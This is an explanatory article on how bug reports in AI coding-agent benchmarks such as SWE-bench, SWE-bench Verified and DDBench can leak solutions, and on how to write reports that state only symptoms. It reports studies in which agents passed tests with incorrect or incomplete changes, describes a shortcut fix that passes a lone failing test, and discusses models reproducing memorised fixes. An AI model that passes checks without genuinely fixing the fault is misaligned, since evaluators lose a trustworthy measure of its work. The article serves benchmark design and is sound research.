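# Writing bug reports for AI agent evaluations: stating symptoms without revealing the cause

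## What a debugging task gives an AI agent

Debugging means finding out why a program works incorrectly and fixing its code. To test whether an AI system can do this, a task designer gives it a faulty program and a bug report, which is a written description of what goes wrong. The system is usually an agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it submits a result. Automated tests then score the edited program.

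A bug report may describe only symptoms, meaning the problems someone can observe by running the software without reading its source code. The agent must then find the root cause, which is the code and behavior that produce those symptoms. But many reports contain more than symptoms, and the agent has less debugging left to do if the report names the faulty function.

### The parts of a task

In a constructed example, the invoice bug, a billing program gives a customer's January total as 300.00 instead of 310.00 because it leaves out a 10.00 order from 15:00 on 31 January. The invoice code counts orders that fall before a limit, which it gets from a shared function called `period_end`. That function should return 1 February 00:00, the first moment after the month, but it returns 31 January 00:00, so the invoice omits every order from the last day of the month. The program's tax report uses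 the same function and omits the same orders. The wrong total is the symptom, and the early date from `period_end` is the root cause.

To turn a fixed bug into a task, a designer starts with a snapshot of the code from before the fix. The agent gets the snapshot, a bug report and the means to run the program. The report may be as short as "My January invoice shows 300.00, but my orders add up to 310.00." In mini-swe-agent, a simple and widely used agent program, the model writes out its reasoning about the next step and then issues shell commands. The agent program runs the commands in an isolated environment and returns the output, which the model uses to decide its next step. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36.6 steps per run across 8,649 runs of mini-swe-agent on bug reports.

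When the agent submits its change, the designer runs the scoring tests. At least one is a failing test, an automated check that fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is fixed. For the invoice bug, it might create the January invoice with the late order in it and compare the total with 310.00. Other tests pass before and after the fix, and they catch changes that break something else. Designers usually hide the scoring tests from the agent. They also withhold the reference fix, the known correct change, which here makes `period_end` return 1 February 00:00. The designer needs it to confirm that the tests can pass, but the agent's change may look different and still pass them.

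### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Most such tasks follow the format of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which took its tasks from the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Users report bugs there by opening issues, and developers propose fixes as pull requests, which are sets of changes that the project can accept or refuse. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the pull requests in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

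In each task, the issue becomes the report, and the pull request supplies the tests and the reference fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the reference fix changes about 33 of them. A report that names a file or function therefore saves the agent a lot of searching, whether or not it changes the outcome. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated some leaks. They put early comments on the pull request, where developers tend to suggest solutions, in a separate field and left it out of their experiments, but they kept suggestions made in the issue itself.

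A year later, OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, as *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. Three developers rated each task, and the harshest rating counted. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for reports that left too much unsaid and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. After dropping 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, OpenAI released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The two rated criteria covered tasks that were unfairly hard, not reports that gave the answer away.

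One task that OpenAI presents as a good sample comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The report consists of a few lines of code that call the function `kernS` on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", followed by the error message. The failing test makes the same call and checks the result. The error message includes the name of the variable that the code reads before setting it, which puts the reader close to the root cause. It is still a symptom rather than a leak, because any user could have seen it.

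OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems and solutions in training. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. The format is still widely used, and much of the research on how bug reports affect agents relies on these 500 tasks.

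### Where the report comes from

SWE-bench uses the unedited text of real issues. That keeps the task realistic, but the designer has to accept whatever the issue's author included, even a guess at the cause or a finished fix.

Other designers rewrite the issue. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 historical bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. For each bug, a language model drafted a description of the symptoms from the original issue or pull request, and five researchers checked the draft against the source. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) edits the problem statement and adds a list of requirements based on the scoring tests, to settle ambiguities that would otherwise cause a competent agent to fail.

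A designer can also create bugs deliberately. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) produced about 50,000 tasks by breaking working code in 128 Python projects, for instance by having a model rewrite a function badly or by undoing an old fix. Except for about 700 that came from undoing old fixes, these bugs had no issue written by a user, so a language model wrote the reports. It saw the change that introduced the bug, the source of a failing test and the test output, and was told to describe how to reproduce the problem without explaining the cause or the fix or mentioning which test failed. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a similar process, in which the model plays the part of a user.

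Generated bug reports are cheap, at a few cents each in SWE-smith, and the designer controls their style. Their weakness is that the writer knows the root cause while trying to sound like someone who doesn't. Yang and colleagues built the SWE-smith tasks for training and say they don't suit evaluation as they stand, because the agent can read the failing tests in the code and nobody checked the generated text for missing requirements or leaked solutions.

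### What a bug report contains

Bruno and colleagues labeled the contents of the 441 issues in SWE-bench Verified that report bugs (the other 59 ask for features or reorganized code). The table shows the share of these reports that contain each main kind of information, and how each kind might read for the invoice bug.

| Kind of information | In a report on the invoice bug | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
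| Observed behavior | The January invoice shows 300.00 | 98% |
| Steps to reproduce | Enter an order at 15:00 on 31 January, then create the January invoice | 85% |
| Expected behavior | The total should be 310.00 | 66% |
| Environment | The program's version and the operating system | 48% |
| Reference | A link to an older issue about month ends | 46% |
| Suggested fix, in words | `period_end` should return the start of the next month | 19% |
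| Location cue, function | The fault is in `period_end` | 18% |
| Location cue, line | The last line of `period_end` is wrong | 14% |
| Suggested fix, in code | A corrected version of `period_end` | 9% |

The lower figures are approximate. The two people who labeled each report often disagreed about what counts as pointing to a function, and a third settled their disagreements. Still, nearly every report describes a failure, and a sizable minority also say where the fault is or what to do about it.

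To find out what human developers value in a bug report, *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters from three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 466 responses. The survey asked developers which items they had used when fixing bugs, and which three had helped most. An earlier conference paper on the same survey, also titled *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg, Just and colleagues), gives the percentages. Of the developers who had used steps to reproduce, 83% put them in their top three. The figure was 57% for stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress when a program failed), 51% for test cases, 33% for observed behavior and 22% for expected behavior.

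Zimmermann and colleagues say stack traces and test cases ranked highly because they help narrow the search for the defect. Reporters' ranking of what developers need agreed closely with the developers' own (correlation 0.839), but what reporters actually supplied was almost uncorrelated with that ranking (−0.035), apparently because the most useful items are also the hardest to produce. The survey records opinions from three projects well over a decade ago, so it cannot show which items make a repair succeed. It does show that much of what professional developers ask for is help with finding the cause.

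### Two purposes for one document

Someone who reports a bug to get it fixed has no reason to withhold information. If the customer with the short invoice is a programmer who has traced the fault to `period_end`, saying so saves everyone time. One developer in the 2010 survey felt obliged to match the effort of reporters who tracked down the offending code. Bruno and colleagues found that suggested fixes were associated with more successful repairs by agents too. They advise people to write reports for agents as repair specifications that state what failed, where to start looking, and what kind of change may be needed.

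The same sentence about `period_end` spoils the task for a designer who wants to know whether the agent can find the fault. Yan and colleagues reject any candidate bug whose issue thread already names the faulty function or describes the fix, because an agent could write the change from the issue alone and "bypass the diagnostic process". This is solution leakage, where the task materials contain the fix or enough information to derive it without debugging.

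In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) argue that leaked solutions are a feature of real bug reports rather than a defect, because suggested fixes are common in open-source projects and many projects request them in their issue templates. This is a fair defense of a benchmark meant to predict how an agent will handle issues as people write them. It is a much weaker defense of the claim that a score measures debugging ability, and Brand and Denain acknowledge that the suggested fixes matter when interpreting results.

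The two purposes can also require different amounts of detail about expected behavior, which developers ranked low. A developer who is unsure what the total should be can ask the customer. An agent in a test usually has nobody to ask, and the hidden tests will accept only one answer. So a report for testing has to include less about the cause than an ordinary one, and sometimes more about what the software should do instead.

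### Four ways to reach a fix

Suppose an agent submits a change and the January invoice now shows 310.00. It could have got there in several ways.

The agent may have investigated, using evidence from the code or from running it to form a hypothesis about the cause, then checking that hypothesis against further evidence. For example, the agent creates the invoice, sees that the order from 31 January is missing and suspects that the cutoff comes a day early. But a time-zone error might instead be pushing late orders into February. To test this, the agent enters an order at 00:30 on 31 January, which an early cutoff would drop but a time-zone error of that kind would leave in January. The new order is missing from the invoice too. The agent prints the value of `period_end`, finds 31 January 00:00, corrects the function, then looks for other code that calls it and finds the tax report.

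An agent can skip the checks and guess. It reads that an invoice is short at the end of the month, remembers that date ranges are often wrong by one day, and adds a day somewhere plausible. The guess may be right, or it may be a shortcut. For example, the agent might leave `period_end` alone, add a day to the limit inside the invoice code, and keep orders up to and including the new limit. The January invoice then comes to 310.00, but it would include an order made at exactly midnight on 1 February, and the tax report still omits the last day of the month.

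A hint in the bug report spares the agent the step that matters, which is finding the cause. If the report contains the words "`period_end` returns the wrong date", the agent can open that function and repair it without investigating why the total was short. An agent can also treat the hint as a hypothesis and test it, in which case it still investigates, but with a head start.

A model that remembers a fix needs neither the symptoms nor a hint to produce it. If the billing program were public and its developers had published the fix before the model was trained, the model might reproduce that fix from memory. The same can happen with injected bugs, because the correct code is the original version, which may also be public.

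A single run can mix these. An agent might recall which module handles dates, guess at the function and then run a proper check.

The scoring tests run only on the final code, so a pass does not show how the agent found the fix. An agent that investigated, one that guessed well, one that followed the hint and one that remembered the answer can all submit the same corrected line in `period_end`. Bruno and colleagues note that when a benchmark's bug reports vary in how much information they give, a success may reflect strong reasoning about the code, a highly informative report, or some of each.

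The tests may not separate the correct fix from the shortcut. Jimenez and colleagues report that only 40% of SWE-bench tasks have at least two failing tests, so the rest have just one. If the invoice task had one, which compared the January total with 310.00, the shortcut would pass it. The faulty program handles the midnight order correctly, so a test that passed before the fix could catch the shortcut's error there, if someone had written one. No such test could catch the error in the tax report, which was wrong from the beginning. Any check of the report's January total would have failed on the original code, and would count toward the score only if the designer had included it among the failing tests.

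## How much suggested fixes, locations and logs help an agent

### Solutions already in the report

Researchers first noticed that bug reports can give away the solution when they read the reports for tasks an agent had passed. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studied SWE-agent running GPT-4, then the leading open-source agent on the SWE-bench leaderboard. For each of 251 tasks whose test logs confirmed a pass, three of the authors compared the agent's change with the reference fix, the report and the comments under it. In 82 tasks (32.67%), the report or comments already contained the solution. In another 78, the agent's change was incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place but still passed the tests. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's score on the full benchmark from 12.47% to 3.97%.

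Aleithan's master's thesis (2025) revised the counts and split them into full solutions (22.71% of the passes) and hints (10.76%). One hint is in a bug report for Django, a web framework. The report describes a security hole, in which a password-reset token stays valid after the user changes their email address, and names the function that should take the address into account. An agent that reads this still has to write the line of code, but it doesn't have to diagnose the bug.

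These figures include solutions found in comments that the agent never saw. Jimenez and colleagues have said on the project's GitHub page that leaderboard entries may not use the comments in any way. When OpenAI screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified, it likewise told annotators not to read the discussion below an issue, because an agent gets only the main text. Aleithan and colleagues wrote that agents do receive the comments as input, and Aleithan repeated this in the thesis. The published counts do not separate solutions that appeared only in the comments, and so gave the agent no help, from solutions in the report itself. Some reports certainly did contain the solution, such as a SymPy issue that includes the exact code of the fix.

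Bruno and colleagues labelled only the text of the reports in SWE-bench Verified, so their labels avoid the dispute. Many of the reports suggest a fix. Two of the researchers compared 114 suggested fixes with the reference fixes and judged 68 complete, 29 partial, 13 a different solution and 4 misleading. So up to 15% of the 441 reports contain a complete fix.

On the same benchmark, Aleithan and colleagues had counted leaks in 37 of the 112 tasks that a weak agent solved, or 33%. Those tasks probably included a disproportionate number with the answer in the report, whereas the other percentage is a share of all bug reports. Leaving out the comments lowers the estimate of leakage, but a substantial amount remains.

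A solution in the report may also make no difference if the agent could have fixed the bug without it. Aleithan's thesis includes an early test of this with another agent, AutoCodeRover, running GPT-4o. Of 94 tasks it had solved, 64 had some kind of leak. Aleithan deleted the leaks and reran the agent, which still solved 39 of the 64.

The other 25 tasks are hard to interpret. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these tasks would probably have failed on a second attempt even with the report unchanged, and the thesis doesn't include a second run with unchanged reports. The edits were also inconsistent. Aleithan deleted a proposed repair from one Django report but kept the name of the faulty function and the faulty line. In other reports, Aleithan deleted the expected behavior, which an agent may need to pass the tests.

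### Which reports agents do well on

Bruno and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale. They ran mini-swe-agent on all 441 bug reports with three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Each model tried each report three times, for a total of 3,969 runs. They then compared how often the agent succeeded on reports with and without a given kind of information.

They report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so an agent that passes 70% of the time has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. An odds ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies those odds. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means success becomes less likely.

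To estimate the ratios, they fitted this kind of equation to the runs:

log(p/(1−p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + u

Each x describes the report or the run. For instance, one x is 1 if the report suggests a fix in code and 0 otherwise. The b in front of each x measures how much that x matters, and the odds ratio is e raised to the power b. The last term, u, takes a different value for each bug and accounts for anything else that makes that bug easy or hard, which makes this a mixed-effects model. Bruno and colleagues also included the length of the report, the size of the reference fix, whether the report contains code, which model was running, and developers' estimates of how long the fix would take.

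The table gives the main results. If a 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect at all.

| Information in the report | Odds ratio for a pass | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested fix, in code | 3.97 | 1.21 to 13.01 |
| Suggested fix, in words | 3.16 | 1.41 to 7.07 |
| Location cue, file | 2.75 | 0.66 to 11.52 |
| Location cue, line | 2.12 | 0.83 to 5.38 |
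| Location cue, function | 2.07 | 0.95 to 4.54 |
| Steps to reproduce | 1.89 | 0.70 to 5.12 |
| Expected behavior | 1.18 | 0.60 to 2.30 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.42 to 1.60 |
| Reference | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.89 |

Suggested fixes are the only kind of information with a clear positive link to success (odds ratio 3.97). The ratio applies to the odds of passing, not the pass rate, so the change in pass rate depends on the starting point. It would raise an agent's pass rate from 20% to about 50% on one task, and from 70% to about 90% on another.

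The ratios for location cues are all above 1, but their intervals are wide. For example, only 22 of the reports name a file, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The table is therefore not evidence that locations don't help. The study provides even less evidence about the effect of describing observed behavior, because almost every report describes it, leaving very few for comparison.

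Bruno and colleagues explain the negative result for references by suggesting that reports with links tend to leave important context in another document, so the agent lacks that context. The result probably does not mean that the links themselves do harm.

When Bruno and colleagues fitted the equation to each model separately, the ratio for suggestions in words was between 4.66 and 9.44, and all three intervals excluded 1, the value for no effect. The ratio for suggestions in code was also above 1 for all three models, but the interval for MiniMax M2.5 included 1. Bruno and colleagues also summarize an earlier study by Meng and colleagues, which used a language model to score the information in SWE-bench Verified reports and compared the scores with the results of six repair systems. In that study too, information about the solution and the location had the strongest link to success.

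The suggestions may not have caused the extra passes. A user is more likely to propose a fix for a bug that is easy to understand, and an agent is more likely to solve such a bug with or without the proposal. The difficulty estimates and the size of the reference fix account for some of this. Both matter a great deal, and each step up the three-level difficulty scale halves the odds of a pass. But they are rough measures, and an experiment would better separate the effect of the report's wording from the effect of the bug.

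### Deleting information from the same report

Bruno and colleagues kept the bug the same and changed only the report. They picked the 65 reports that contain a summary, observed behavior, behavioral context (steps to reproduce and expected behavior), a location cue and a suggested fix. To make the baseline version of each report, they removed text that belonged to none of their categories, such as leftover template wording. They then made seven more versions by deleting one category or a combination of categories.

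Deleting text can leave sentences that no longer make sense, so two authors checked all 520 versions. One report had a faulty line of code followed by "this line produces" and a warning message. With the code deleted, "this line" referred to nothing, so they cut the sentence down to the warning. Each of the three models then tried every version three times, for 4,680 runs in all. Each odds ratio in the table compares a version with the baseline.

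| Deleted from the report | Odds ratio for a pass | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.15 | 0.78 to 1.72 |
| Observed behavior | 0.87 | 0.59 to 1.29 |
| Steps to reproduce and expected behavior | 0.82 | 0.56 to 1.21 |
| Location cues | 0.78 | 0.53 to 1.14 |
| Suggested fixes | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Location cues and suggested fixes | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.61 |
| Location cues, suggested fixes, steps to reproduce and expected behavior | 0.38 | 0.27 to 0.56 |

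Deleting the suggested fixes lowered the odds of success by about a third, and deleting both the fixes and the location cues lowered them by more than half. Deleting any other single category had no clear effect.

The experiment by Bruno and colleagues does not show whether suggested fixes and locations interact or have separate effects. They conclude that location cues become critical when there is no suggested fix. But if the two deletions acted independently, the ratio for deleting both would be 0.78 × 0.65, or 0.51, which is well within the interval for the combined deletion.

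Deleting the location cues alone might do little because a suggested fix usually reveals the location too. In the invoice example, a designer could delete every sentence about where the fault is and still leave "`period_end` should return the start of the next month". Removing the fix but keeping the function's name probably also leaves some help in the report, since the estimated loss was smaller than when both were removed.

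Developers surveyed by Zimmermann and colleagues valued steps to reproduce above almost everything else, but the agents did almost as well without them. With the fixes and locations already gone, deleting the steps and the expected behavior too lowered the ratio only from 0.42 to 0.38. These agents could read and run the code, and a summary with the observed behavior was often enough to start from. The result may not hold for bugs that are hard to trigger.

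Suggested fixes helped mainly when they described the whole solution. Deleting a complete suggestion reduced the chance of a successful repair by 11%, while deleting a partial one left it unchanged. This fits the idea that agents were using the answer itself.

Agents also took more steps when the report left out both suggested fixes and locations. The shorter report cost less to read, but the extra steps raised the average cost of an attempt by 15% for GPT-5-mini, 3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 39% for MiniMax M2.5. A clue can therefore make a run cheaper even when it does not change the result, and the pass rate alone does not measure that saving.

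The size of the loss varied by model. The ratio for deleting both was 0.22 for MiniMax M2.5 and 0.37 for GPT-5-mini, but 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose interval included 1. With only 65 bugs, the figures for individual models are rough. The bugs are also unusual because each reporter already had some idea of the location and the repair. Deleting a clue has no effect if the model has memorized the fix, so the effect could be larger on unfamiliar code.

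### From an odds ratio to a pass rate

A task that an agent solves 70% of the time with the baseline report illustrates what 0.42 means. That rate is close to the study's overall success rate of 65%.

- The odds with the baseline report are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33.
- Without locations and suggested fixes, they are 2.33 × 0.42 = 0.98.
- Converted back to a probability, this is 0.98/(1 + 0.98), or about 49%.

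The large fall from 70% to 49% applies to a single task, because the ratio comes from a mixed-effects model in which each task has its own value of u. A benchmark with an average score of 70% would probably lose fewer than 21 points, because few of its tasks sit at exactly 70% and the same ratio lowers very high and very low solve rates by fewer points. A task that an agent solves 98% of the time drops only to about 95%, and one it solves 5% of the time drops to about 2%.

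The tasks in this study varied a lot. Across the eight models that Bruno and colleagues fitted, the standard deviation of u ranged from 2.42 to 5.48. Even at 2.42, a task one standard deviation above an even chance has a pass rate of 92%, and one the same distance below has a pass rate of 8%. If u follows a bell curve, which is an assumption of such models, an average pass rate of 70% would fall to about 59% with the smallest standard deviation and about 64% with the largest. These approximations are a better guide to a benchmark's overall score than the single-task figure of 49%.

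For the same reason, comparing odds ratios between studies is risky. Scores on two benchmarks could fall by the same number of points after the same deletion and still give different odds ratios, because one benchmark has a wider mix of easy and hard tasks.

### Adding logs and notes to the symptoms

Suggested fixes are an extreme kind of help, so a designer might delete them but still wonder whether to include a stack trace or a log, which a real developer would often have. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of such evidence with DDBench, their benchmark of 60 bugs in distributed systems. They gave agents each bug under two conditions. In the symptom-only condition, the agent got the code and a description of the symptoms. In the other, it also got one to three short files of evidence.

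The evidence had a median length of roughly 250 words. It included notes from looking through the code for 55% of the bugs, test output for 42%, and crash output for 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 gathered the evidence by investigating the faulty program. It was not allowed to name the defect, and the researchers reviewed the results.

Ten models, all using mini-swe-agent, tried each bug once per condition. The main results come from the 31 hardest bugs, which require an agent to reason about how several machines interact or about events that can happen in different orders. The median fix adds or removes only eight lines in total, but it is hard to find out which lines. None of the ten models fixed a bug in BookKeeper, a storage system, that needed an 11-line fix.

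The models passed 31.0% of the time with symptoms alone and 50.0% of the time with the added evidence. Of the 310 pairs of runs, each with the same model and bug, 72 went from fail to pass, 13 went from pass to fail, and 225 did not change. Each model had only one attempt per condition, so some changes in both directions are luck, but luck alone would not produce 72 gains and only 13 losses.

| Model | Pass rate, symptoms only | Pass rate, added evidence | Gain in points | Change in cost |
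|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6% | 64.5% | 12.9 | −55.1% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 45.2% | 61.3% | 16.1 | −23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% | 58.1% | 16.1 | −50.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 41.9% | 67.7% | 25.8 | −14.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.3% | 48.4% | 16.1 | −36.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.3% | 38.7% | 6.5 | −32.6% |
| GLM 5 | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.1 | −28.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 19.4% | 38.7% | 19.4 | −8.6% |
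| GLM 4.7 | 9.7% | 48.4% | 38.7 | −51.5% |
| GPT OSS (120B) | 6.5% | 29.0% | 22.6 | −11.5% |

Yan and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.22 for the added evidence, from a mixed-effects model with separate terms for each bug and each AI model. Applying that ratio directly to the overall pass rate of 31% would give about 65%, but the actual rate was 50%, which illustrates the warning about averages.

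All ten models improved with the added evidence. The four that did best on symptoms alone gained 17.7 points on average, and the four that did worst gained 24.2. Yan and colleagues say this is because strong models can make up for missing evidence by exploring more, while weak ones cannot. But the weak models had also failed more bugs, so they had more room to improve. The net gain was 32% of previously failed bugs for the top four and 29% for the bottom four, so the evidence does not seem to have helped weak models with a larger share of their failures.

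The evidence saved the strong models more effort. The top four used 44.5% fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per bug, compared with 25.2% fewer for the bottom four. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 3.11 million tokens per bug to 1.21 million. The evidence mainly shortened the search for the fault. On average across all ten models, agents read fewer files and made their first edit at step 21 instead of step 32, but they made about the same number of edits. Agents saved steps even on bugs they failed to fix both with and without the evidence.

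The added evidence also changed the rankings. GPT 5.4 tied for third on symptoms alone and came first with the evidence. GLM 4.7 rose from second-to-last place to a tie for fifth. With the evidence, GLM 4.7 passed more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on symptoms alone, at $0.60 per bug instead of $2.31. Leaderboards built on the same bugs could therefore rank the models differently depending on what the reports include. But with only 31 bugs, each one changes a model's pass rate by 3.2 percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little. Claude Opus 4.6 passed on four more bugs with the evidence, and a gain that size in one model could be due to chance.

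Logs helped less on easier bugs. The pass rate rose from 48.0% to 62.7% on 15 bugs of medium difficulty, and from 67.9% to 77.1% on the 14 easiest. Most of the easiest bugs are crashes that a particular input triggers inside one program, and models could often diagnose them from the symptoms, so a log added less.

The experiment cannot show which part of the evidence helped, because agents got all of it or none. A crash log records what any user could have captured, while a note from someone who has searched the code may direct the agent to the right file. A designer would want to treat these differently, but the 50.0% result combines their effects. The result for bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations rose from 30% to 75%, perhaps because stack traces show which operations were stuck, but only four of the 31 bugs were of this type.

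Results could also differ with other agents or with evidence from other sources. Neither this study nor the one by Bruno and colleagues tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may need less help of either kind.

### When accurate evidence misleads

Yan and colleagues examined three of the hardest bugs to see why evidence helps or fails to help. It helped most clearly with a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other distributed programs. After a crash and recovery, some records ended up with outdated access permissions. Given only the symptoms, nine of the ten models failed. They read widely in the relevant code, but the fault is visible only in the state of the running program after a recovery. When the evidence included the permissions table from after the recovery, all ten models fixed the bug.

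For a bug in a library called Raft, the evidence mostly saved time. The program could freeze during shutdown because one task waited for another that had already stopped. An agent can work this out from the code, but only by considering many possible orders of events. A listing of what each task was doing showed which one was stuck. With it, four more models passed, none got worse, and Kimi K2.5 finished in 36 steps instead of 225.

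The third bug, Kvrocks-3356, had the opposite result. Kvrocks is a database whose main server can have copies, called replicas, on other machines. The main server logs recent changes and sends them to each replica. In the faulty version, the part that sends the changes gets stuck when a replica is slow to receive them. The replica falls behind, and the main server has to keep more and more of its log until the disk fills up.

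The added evidence was the output of a test that reproduces the problem. It correctly showed that the server's data had grown by 541,596 KB, above the test's limit of 512 MB. By default, Kvrocks also limits the total size of its log to 512 MB. That log limit was not the fault, but Claude Opus 4.6 fixated on the matching number. It had read the faulty sending code by step 15, yet it came back to the 512 MB figure or the log limit in 52 of its 205 reasoning steps, and it spent 45 steps reading the source code of the storage engine underneath Kvrocks.

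At step 128 the model identified the real cause, but thirty steps later it decided the storage settings were to blame after all. Its final change only lowered the defaults for how much log to keep. Without the evidence, the same model had changed the sending code and passed in 49 steps. GLM 5 also passed without the evidence and ran out of time with it. This happened even though the instructions told agents to treat the evidence critically.

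Yan and colleagues explain the three cases by how many steps of cause and effect separate the evidence from the fault. In Raft, the list of stuck tasks was right next to the fault. In Kvrocks, the disk measurement was several steps away, because a blocked send makes a replica lag, the lag lengthens the log, and the longer log fills the disk. On this view, a designer who adds evidence should consider both whether it is true and how close it is to the fault. The idea is plausible, but it rests on three bugs that the researchers chose.

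The Kvrocks result is also weaker than the pass and fail suggest. The changes made without the added evidence passed, but they stayed only about 6% under the test's 512 MB limit. They also left out two parts of the developers' fix: a time limit on sending and a way to disconnect the slow replica. Yan and colleagues therefore present the case as an example of a model fixating on a wrong idea, not as a measure of how often added evidence turns a pass into a failure.

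## Writing a report that states only what a user could observe

DDBench's symptom-only condition works only if the descriptions contain nothing but symptoms. Yan and colleagues published the rules they used to write and check these descriptions, and the rules are detailed enough for another designer to follow.

### Choosing the bugs

Before anyone wrote a description, a language model searched the public records of 13 distributed systems for fixed bugs and screened each one. It rejected bugs that could be diagnosed from a stack trace or error log alone, or from the code alone. It also rejected bugs whose fixes touched many unrelated parts of the program, and bugs whose GitHub discussion already named the faulty function or described how to fix it.

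The rule about GitHub discussions is stricter than necessary. The agent gets a rewritten description, so a designer could keep the bug and leave out the function's name. Rejecting the bug is safer because nobody can accidentally copy the diagnosis into the description. But it also removes bugs that users diagnosed in public, which may be easier than the rest.

The rule against bugs that could be diagnosed from a log or the code alone did not exclude every easy case. The 14 easiest bugs included crashes.

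For each accepted bug, the model wrote a description of the symptoms and a separate solution document. The solution document lists the files the fix changes and explains how to reason from the symptoms to the root cause. The agent under test never sees the solution document, but the later checks compare the description with it.

### Sorting facts by how someone could learn them

Yan and colleagues sort the facts about a bug into three tiers:

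- Observable facts are those that someone can learn by running the software, such as a wrong result, missing data, a timeout or an error message on the screen. They stay in the description.
- Runtime facts require a developer's tools, such as logs, debuggers and stack traces. They go into separate evidence files, provided that they don't reveal the fix, and the agent gets those files only in the condition with added evidence.
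- Source facts require reading the code. They include the root cause, the location of the fix and the earlier change that introduced the bug. The designer deletes them.

Yan and colleagues use a "fresh developer test" to decide what belongs in the description. Every sentence must be one that a person could write after running the software and seeing it fail, without reading the source code. An error message passes even if it points close to the fault, because the test doesn't consider how much a sentence helps the solver. A remark that "the date logic looks wrong" fails, however vague it is, because the writer would need to have read the code.

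The line between observable and runtime facts depends on the software. A server operator may have to search a log for a stack trace, but a person who runs a Python script sees the trace on the screen, with file and function names. People who use a library also call its functions by name. In the SymPy bug that OpenAI presents as a good sample, the call to `kernS` fails, so any report of the bug has to mention that function. A designer who adapts these rules to a library should therefore treat a function as observable if the user called it.

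### Scanning a leaky report for forbidden words

Suppose the customer with the short invoice is a programmer who has read the billing code, and sends this report:

> My January invoice shows 300.00, but my orders add up to 310.00. The missing order is for 10.00, and I placed it at 15:00 on 31 January. With debug logging on, the program prints "selecting orders before 31 January 00:00". That cutoff is a day too early because `period_end` doesn't move on to the start of the next month. The fault is in the date handling, not in the invoices. The bug appeared with the change that gave invoices and the tax report the same date code.

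The first check in DDBench is a word scan. The model collects terms from the solution document, including the names of functions, variables, constants and files, and the numbers of related issues and pull requests. It then searches the description for these terms and anything else that looks like a file path, an internal constant or a reference to a code change. DDBench also forbids error messages that are in the source code but never reach the user.

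For the invoice bug, the list would include `period_end` and the name of the file that contains it. The scan would flag the sentence "`period_end` returns the wrong date" and probably nothing else in the report.

Scanning a report for words from the fix takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can also flag harmless text. If the fix changed a variable called `total`, the scan would flag any sentence about the invoice total, so someone still has to judge each match.

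### Leaks that a word scan misses

The model next reads the description for meaning, looking for five kinds of leak. Four of them are in the customer's report.

The sentence "The program compares each order with a cutoff that comes a day too early" describes the internal mechanism. The customer can see that an order is missing, but not that the program compares orders with a cutoff. Although the sentence uses no names from the code, it gives the agent most of the diagnosis.

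The sentence "The bug arrived with the change that gave invoices and the tax report the same date code" identifies the change that introduced the bug. DDBench gives the agent the project's history up to the faulty version, so the agent could look up such a change and read a few edited lines instead of the whole codebase. Yan and colleagues replace references to such changes with a range of versions, which a user could find by installing each version.

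"The fault is in the date handling, not in the invoices" names a subsystem, which rules out most of the program even without giving a function or a file. A report can still name parts of the program that users can see, such as "the invoice page."

A bug report can reveal the fix by stating what the code fails to do. Given the report "the end of the period does not move on to the start of the next month", an agent only has to make the code move it. Yan and colleagues give the patterns "does not populate X" and "does not call Y after Z" as examples. Other negative sentences are harmless. Given "the invoice does not include my order", the agent still has to work out how to produce a correct invoice.

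The fifth kind of leak is a report that amounts to the diagnosis when read as a whole, even if every sentence in it is acceptable. Suppose the customer has never seen the code but has done some experiments:

> The invoice includes an order placed at 23:59 on 30 January but omits one placed at 00:00 on 31 January. The same thing happens on the last day of April, and the tax report omits the same orders.

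Anyone could observe all of this, but together the sentences show that the limit falls at the start of the month's last day, and they strongly suggest that the invoice and the tax report use the same limit. The main thing left to find is the name of the function.

The fresh developer test can't catch this, because it applies to one sentence at a time. Yan and colleagues therefore also compare the whole description with the root cause in the solution document. The version of their instructions printed in the paper doesn't include a rule for which facts to cut. A reasonable choice is to keep what the customer would notice first and drop the experiments that narrow down the cause, because designing those experiments is part of debugging.

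### The rewritten invoice report

The table sorts the sentences of the leaky report into the three tiers.

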